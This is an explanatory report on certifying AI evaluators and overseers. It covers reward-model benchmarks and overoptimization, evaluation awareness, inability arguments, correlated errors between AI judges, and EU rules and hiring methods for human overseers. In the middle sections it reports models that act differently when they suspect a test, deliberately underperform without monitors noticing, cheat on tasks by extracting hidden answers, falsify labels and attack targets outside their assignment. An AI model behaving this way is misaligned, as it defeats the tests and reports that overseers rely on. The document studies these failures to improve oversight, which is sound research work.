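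The negative figure comes from five high-scoring reward models that did not suit the language model, so it does not mean that accuracy does harm. Three of the five were built on Llama 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 8B but was further trained differently, and the other two were trained on a different set of prompts. Among the nine reward models that did suit the language model, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. In this experiment, the benchmark could screen out terrible reward models but could not rank the decent ones.

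Frick and colleagues reported a more encouraging result a year earlier. They used nine popular reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the copies' answers without knowing which was which. Scores on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, reached a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings, and a reward model's skill at ranking models showed almost no correlation with them.

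With nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measure's result is probably partly due to luck. Certifiers may still find it useful that a reward model's score in its weakest categories tended to predict training results better than its average score did, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness it finds.

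In a larger test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They used another reward model as a proxy for true quality, which is a weakness, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers instead.

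### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives almost the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write. They call the spread of these scores the *reward variance*.

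A small example shows the effect. Suppose a language model gives a good, a fair or a poor answer with equal probability. Two reward models score these answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | True quality | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

The narrow model ranks all three pairs correctly. The rest of its scale covers answers that this language model almost never writes. The wide model wrongly ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%.

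In the simplest form of training, each answer y has a number θ(y), and its probability π(y) is proportional to e raised to the power θ(y). One training step changes this number by

$$\Delta\theta(y) = \eta\,\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where η is the step size, r(y) is the answer's score and V is the average score, which is 0.5 for both reward models. With a step size of 10, the narrow model raises θ for the good answer by 10 × ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.033, and the wide model raises it by 1.33. After one step, the probability of a good answer has risen from 33% to 34% with the narrow model and to 78% with the wide one. Average quality has risen from 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.82 respectively.

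The order reverses if the two reward models choose between two answers instead. The narrow model always picks the better one, for an average quality of 0.72. The wide model sometimes scores a poor answer above a fair one, so its average is 0.61. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which helps explain why benchmarks predict performance at that task better.

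A developer could fix the narrow model by stretching its scores, but its perfect accuracy would not alert her to the problem. The right amount of stretching also depends on the language model, because a different one might often write answers that the narrow model already separates well.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters with each of six reward models, which they had put on the same scale. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six reward models is a very small sample, and one was a perfectly accurate model that they had deliberately given a low variance, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. Accuracy also matters more in longer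 training, because true quality may start to fall once a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors.

Shang and colleagues found another reason, which follows from the same formula. An answer's θ rises in proportion to its current probability, so a common mediocre answer can crowd out a rare excellent one. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a score of 0.8, an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a score of 1, and everything else scores −1. The average score is then −0.44, and θ rises about 26 times as fast for the mediocre answer as for the excellent one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score can therefore speed up training, though this would count as an error on a benchmark.

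Shang and colleagues therefore propose a modified accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average, since training will seldom make such answers more likely. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations remained weak. To compute it, a certifier needs sample answers from the language model that the reward model will train, so a single public leaderboard cannot supply it.

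### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a language model against a reward model can improve it at first but make it worse if training goes on too long. This is a case of Goodhart's law, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so the experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Smaller reward models were trained on its preferences. The experiments then optimized a language model for the scores of one smaller model and tracked the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, called the "gold" score.

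The amount of optimization is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the optimized model gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the average gain in the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

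where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on its data. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 16 answers gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Someone who watched only the smaller reward model's scores would think that choosing among 60,000 answers was best.

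Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method does not indicate a safe limit for the other.

Later work has extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for training also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain, which the original study had not been able to describe as neatly. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer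 allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Raising K helps only until it reaches about log M, after which the developer risks optimizing for the reward model's errors. Adding data also helps little, because going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%. Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model in which answer quality is normally distributed. It closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model again supplied the preferences, so the formula has not been tested on human preferences.

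Models trained with two judges that have nearly the same benchmark scores can start to decline at very different times. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers used each judge to train the same language model. The measured reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

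The difference may lie in the judges' reasons. On one benchmark, RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time, but 59% of those correct verdicts came with a poor reason, such as praise for bullet points in a reply whose merit was its sympathy. The share was 40% for Qwen3-14B. A language model trained with such a judge can learn to produce the bullet points without the sympathy. Two judges are too few to prove this explanation, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. Still, a certifier can read a sample of a judge's reasons with little effort before letting anyone train with it.

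### What a benchmark certificate should specify

A certificate that gives only a benchmark score leaves out most of what determines whether the evaluator will work for its intended use. The certificate should first name that use. If a certifier has tested a reward model only on choosing answers, she should certify it only for choosing answers.

The certificate should also specify the model whose answers the evaluator will judge and the kind of prompts. For a reward model used in training, this should be the language model at the start of training, since the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the reward model from the leaderboard. This produces a new reward model, which needs its own certificate.

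Finally, the certificate should limit the strength of optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the limit is a number of answers, such as 16. For training, it is a KL divergence for a named algorithm, because the same divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization under different algorithms. To find the limit, the certifier can run a trial, have people grade samples of the answers at several stages, and choose a point well before their grades stop rising. Full training runs are expensive, which is why people wanted benchmarks. A certifier who cannot pay for a trial can still use a benchmark to reject the worst reward models, but has little basis for certifying the rest for use in training.

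## Certifying an AI system as a trustworthy overseer

Benchmark scores and agreement with human labels indicate how well an AI system can judge, but an overseer also has to report what it finds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an AI overseer called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before a coding agent runs them and blocks the unsafe ones. Good benchmark scores would not show whether that model would let through a command it recognised as dangerous.

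A certifier might trust an AI overseer because it behaved well in tests, is too weak to hide misconduct, or is independent of the system it watches.

| Ground for trust | What she measures | What she infers | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | How often it misbehaves in tests | How often it would misbehave in use | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Weakness | How well it does at tasks that concealment would require | It could not hide misconduct even if it tried | It did its best, and concealment really requires those skills |
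| Independence | How often its mistakes coincide with those of other systems | It will catch what they miss | Mistakes coincide no more often in use than in the test |

All three assumptions become harder to defend as models become more capable.

### Good behaviour in tests

Suppose a certifier gives an overseer 1,000 chances to hide a fault, and it never does. The certifier can then be 95% confident that the overseer would hide a fault less than about 0.3% of the time in similar cases. But this result applies to real use only if the overseer behaves the same way there as in the test. That assumption may fail because a model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it otherwise would.

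Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, reported that the rate of such awareness in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A year later, according to OpenAI, Apollo found it in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work, Astra's rate was 9.6%, more than three times the 2.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the rate depends so much on the scenario, figures from different tests don't form a single trend.

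Most of the other evidence from 2026 also suggests that evaluation awareness is increasing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 voiced it more than Anthropic's other recent models, but that an automated auditing tool called Petri gave the opposite result, which Anthropic believed was wrong.

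Voiced awareness is itself a proxy, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of suspicion in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the model's system card, reports that this method found suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, the internal method found awareness in 6.8%, the model voiced it in 1.1%, and both happened in only 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Someone who read only the model's words would have missed about 96% of the turns that the internal method identified. The internal method is also an imperfect proxy, since it gave no clear sign of awareness in almost three quarters of the turns in which the model voiced it.

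It is difficult to correct for test awareness by discarding the affected tests, because an overseer may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose an overseer hides 2% of faults when it believes nobody is testing it and none when it suspects a test. It recognises 500 of 1,000 tests but says so in only 200. The certifier sees 10 failures, a rate of 1%. Discarding the 200 tests raises the rate to 10 in 800, or 1.25%, still well below 2%. The error could be larger if the overseer is best at recognising the tests with the most tempting opportunities to hide faults, because those may well look the most artificial.

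### Why developers still rely on the tests

OpenAI tries to make its tests hard for models to recognise by building them from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' use of AI agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% less often for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%.

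Awareness that Astra put into words therefore doesn't explain its better result, but awareness it didn't express might. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of original and simulated turns and asked which was real. Sol wrongly chose Astra's simulated turn 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice clues that Sol missed. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so the monitor would have less to flag.

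A more direct approach is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the internal representations associated with being in a test. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. It offers two explanations: the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or it may recognise suspicious requests partly by thinking "this could be a test", which would also work outside tests. The modest effect is only partly reassuring, because the intervention reduced voiced awareness much more than unvoiced awareness.

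Awareness of being tested would also do little harm if the model suspected a test just as often in real use. OpenAI found that models reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them almost equally often in its simulation and in production. If an overseer cannot tell tests from real use, it should behave the same way in both, even if it behaves well only because it suspects a test. A certifier should therefore compare how often a model suspects a test in real use and in tests, since the difference matters more than either rate alone. However, an overseer that is honest only because it suspects a test may stop being honest once it finds a reliable sign that a case is real.

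Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges, where it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, those 60 runs are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

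One of Apollo's tests comes closer to an overseer's work, because the model had to label data honestly. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. That caution seems right when certifying trustworthiness. The 17 runs with falsified labels are more informative than the 9,983 honest ones, because a model trying to impress its testers would probably not have falsified any.

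NPR found a similar range of opinion among researchers. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems that game a task are not pursuing a goal far beyond it. These views are compatible, because a test that gives good evidence about a crude, habitual fault can still give poor evidence about one that appears only under the conditions Selsam describes.

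GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR (2026) was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these fairly obvious faults, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Later models exploit gaps in scoring less often. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan found GPT-6.2 Astra doing so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. A certifier can't tell from this figure whether OpenAI has removed the behavior or the model has become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks answering such a question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing doesn't provide.

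Developers also collect evidence outside formal tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour. Such evidence can change a developer's assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

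### Too weak to deceive

An *inability argument* is the claim that an overseer could not conceal misconduct even if it tried, so its behaviour in tests must be close to its behaviour outside them. This argument does not require knowing the overseer's goals.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out tests for such an argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Five tests measure *stealth*, a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure *situational awareness*, which here means a model's ability to reason about itself and its deployment and to use that knowledge for a purpose. A model would need both abilities to deceive its developer, so one that fails the tests is very unlikely to succeed at serious deception. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level of either ability.

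This reasoning works only if the tests are easier than real deception. A model that cannot find out in a simple exercise how its developer monitors it is unlikely to evade that monitoring in practice. But a model that fails an unusually hard or unnatural exercise might still manage an easier deception in a real situation. The testers also have to get the model's best performance. If they word the instructions badly or give it too little time to reason, they may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability being tested.

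The model might also fail on purpose. The certifier wants to use a low score to show that the model can't deceive her, but she can trust the score only if the model isn't already deceiving her. This circular reasoning did little harm while models were obviously too weak to fake a low score, but OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed, can deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

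Even with a model that is trying its best, it can be hard to say where its abilities end. METR found this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a person would need. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how it counted these attempts:

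| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of work, and the last is almost seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

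The way a certifier counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at the longest tasks in a test, succeeds honestly in 14, cheats in 12 and fails in 14. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the certifier ignores those attempts and 65% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure puts the time horizon below the length of these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is longer than any task in the test, so the certifier can only extrapolate.

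METR's usual method suits someone who wants to know what honest work a model can do, but for an inability argument it errs toward underestimating the model. A model that finds and extracts a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which is what a certifier fears in an overseer. A certifier who needs an upper limit on a model's abilities should not treat successful cheating as evidence of weakness.

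METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on the expectation that a new model will resemble the last one, and an inability argument is most needed when the new model does not. A time horizon for coding is also only indirect evidence about concealment, since a model that writes mediocre software might still be good at leaving an awkward fact out of a report.

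Anthropic's risk assessments consider both how well a model behaves and what it is unable to do. The alignment risk summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the model's alignment properties and its observed covert capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 adds that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

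Limits of this kind are already in dispute. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. If the limit is a factor of two, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't establish that a model is below it.

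An overseer that is too weak to deceive anyone also misses more faults. Suppose a weak overseer catches 60% of faults, while a strong one catches 90% if it is honest and reports none if it is dishonest. The strong one catches more on average as long as the chance that it is dishonest is below a third. But a certifier who wants to avoid disaster may still prefer the weak one, because it always catches some faults. She could also use both. If the strong overseer is honest and the two miss faults independently, together they catch 96%. If it is dishonest, the weak one still catches 60%.

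### Independent of the system it watches

How much a second overseer adds depends on whether the two overseers miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two overseers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% get past both. The second overseer then catches only 45% of the faults the first one missed, though it catches 90% of faults overall.

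Adding more overseers doesn't solve the problem. The correlation between pairs of overseers doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together, so estimating that requires a further assumption. One standard model, the beta-binomial, assumes that some faults are harder than others for every overseer. Under this model, if each overseer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two overseers' misses is 0.5, three overseers all miss 3.9% of faults and ten all miss 1.3%. Two independent overseers with the same individual miss rate would both miss 1%, which is better than the ten correlated ones.

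Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models share mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

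The 60% isn't the ρ in the formula. An overseer that only approves or rejects has just one way to be wrong on each case, so what matters is whether two overseers are wrong about the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure, κ_p, that covers both situations. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracies, if they made mistakes independently. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ_p is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their final answers.

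When two overseers give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal error rates, κ_p equals ρ, the correlation between their errors. A certifier can therefore estimate ρ by giving both overseers the same cases with known faults. Two overseers that each miss 100 of 1,000 faults should share about 10 misses if their errors are independent and about 55 if ρ is 0.5.

An overseer is also more likely to miss a system's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose a worker model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and an overseer that would answer 80% correctly approves any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer approves about 7% of the worker's wrong answers. But suppose both are wrong on 15% of the questions, instead of the 8% expected by chance, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The overseer then approves wrong answers on 9%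 of all questions, or 22.5% of the worker's wrong answers. A certifier who measured the overseer's miss rate on a different model's mistakes could therefore greatly underestimate it for this worker.

The overseer in this example would put the worker's accuracy at 64% when it is 60%. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to grade another's. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

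Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models to questions based on 8,707 multiple-choice problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, which were scored against a key, the smaller Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

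Earlier work had found that judges favour their own outputs. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more strongly. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that forbidding a model from judging itself is not enough to prevent bias, because a judge can favour any model that makes similar mistakes.

Requiring the overseer to come from a different developer helps only somewhat. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy made more difference, as agreement rose by about 13 points, from 60% to almost 74%, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the other leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, so origin does matter in some groups of models. But a Google model and one from a company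 called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so a certifier who checked only the developers' names would have called them independent.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants a second overseer as capable as the first. Goel and colleagues also found this pattern when they compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Both studies come from 2025 and cover mainly multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor guide to how today's models would share mistakes when reading an agent's logs. Goel and colleagues also did not establish that similarity causes a judge's favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities. These limits are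 good reasons to measure ρ for the specific pair of models on the work they will do.

That measurement covers mistakes, but dishonesty can be correlated too. If 2% of models are untrustworthy, as in the earlier example of a rare defect, two independent overseers are both untrustworthy 0.04% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 1%, roughly 25 times as high. The same correlation raised shared misses by a factor of only 5.5, because the increase is proportionally larger for rarer defects. Two models from the same developer may well share a defect from the same training methods, but a certifier can't estimate this correlation by counting, because she would need many models she already knows to be untrustworthy. She can choose overseers whose developers used different data and methods, though the pair from Google and Writer suggests that she should not rely on the developers'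 claims about how different they are.

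## Qualifications of human raters and overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety function in a regulated product. An organisation therefore cannot rely on another AI system as the only overseer of these systems, and someone must decide which people are fit to oversee them.

### What European law requires

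Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Competence is half of the criterion for a good overseer. Training is a proxy for competence, since a person can complete a course and learn little. Authority and support are working conditions that the employer provides. The requirement doesn't cover honesty or conflicts of interest, so someone whose bonus depends on keeping the system running could meet it. The employer also chooses what to accept as evidence of competence.

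Developers have a separate duty to build systems that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what an overseer must be able to do, including noticing malfunctions, interpreting the output, overriding it, stopping the system safely and staying aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. A certifier could turn most of this list into practical tests, but the article sets no pass mark.

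The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. As with two AI overseers, the second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they look at the same pair of faces and know that the system has reported a match.

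In July 2026 the European Union postponed both articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For AI in machinery, the Commission must add design rules like those in Article 14 to a separate regulation, but the list of provisions it must carry over omits Article 26.

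The same amendment weakened a broader duty in Article 4, which covers *AI literacy*, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Employers used to have to ensure sufficient literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. An employer can now comply with Article 4 by offering a course even if nobody learns from it, but this would not satisfy Article 26, which still requires actual competence. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these may eventually indicate what counts as evidence of competence.

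### Interviews, tests and other hiring methods

Psychologists have spent a century measuring how well the evidence employers use to judge competence predicts job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list average validity coefficients from their 2022 review. Most are lower than Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates, largely because the review removed unjustified corrections for restriction of range.

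| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

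The true coefficient should exceed the last column's figure in about nine settings out of ten. In a *structured interview*, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme. Suppose again that half of all candidates are competent and that a certifier takes the top 20%. If she ranks them by structured interview, about 74% of those she certifies will be competent, or 60% in a setting at the low end. If she ranks them by years of experience, 54% will be, which is barely better than the 50% she would get by choosing at random.

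Methods that resemble the job tend to predict performance better than measures of general ability or personality. This favours asking candidates about real oversight work, such as a time they stopped a release, over giving them a general aptitude test. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit beginners who will learn on the job. A company that hires hundreds of inexperienced raters could still use these tests if it trains the candidates before testing them and making its final choice.

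Combining two methods helps if they measure different things. If each has a validity of r and the correlation between them is ρ, the average of the two standardised scores has a validity of

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}}$$

Two tests that each have a validity of 0.40 have a combined validity of about 0.50 if the correlation between them is 0.3. If the correlation is 0.8, the combined validity is only 0.42, so the second test is probably not worth the candidates' time.

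Selection methods differ in their racial score gaps as well as their validity. White candidates outscore Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, but by 0.23 in structured interviews. A strict cut score on a work sample would therefore exclude more Black candidates, which is a particular problem for a company that wants its raters to represent the public.

The 0.31 coefficient for integrity tests is weak evidence that they predict trustworthiness in an overseer, such as willingness to report an inconvenient fault. It is a correlation with overall job performance, and an employee can perform well without ever having to report something her employer would rather not hear. The coefficient also varies more between settings than any other in the table.

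### An exam compared with supervisors' ratings

Most of these hiring studies measure job performance by asking supervisors to rate their staff, so the coefficients show how well each method predicts a supervisor's opinion. If a test correlates at 0.40 with these ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.3 with the quality of the work, the best first guess for the test's correlation with quality is 0.12.

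Medicine offers a rare chance to compare ratings and exam scores with patient outcomes. Near the end of their hospital training, American doctors receive *milestone ratings* of their competence from their supervisors. Many then take the certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) linked both measures to the outcomes of the doctors' patients. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by their patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

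| Outcome | Change in the rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days, top against bottom quarter on the exam | −8.0% | −13.0% to −3.1% |
| Return to hospital within 7 days, same comparison | −9.3% | −13.0% to −5.7% |
| Death within 30 days, same comparison | −3.5% | −6.7% to −0.4% |
| Death within 7 days, high against low overall rating | +2.7% | −5.2% to +10.6% |

About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The difference at 30 days is also about three per 1,000, which is a smaller percentage reduction because more patients die over the longer period. So the deaths avoided in the first week don't appear to have been merely postponed, though the interval at 30 days is wide. High scorers asked specialists for advice slightly more often. Their patients did not go home sooner and were no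 less likely to return to hospital within 30 days.

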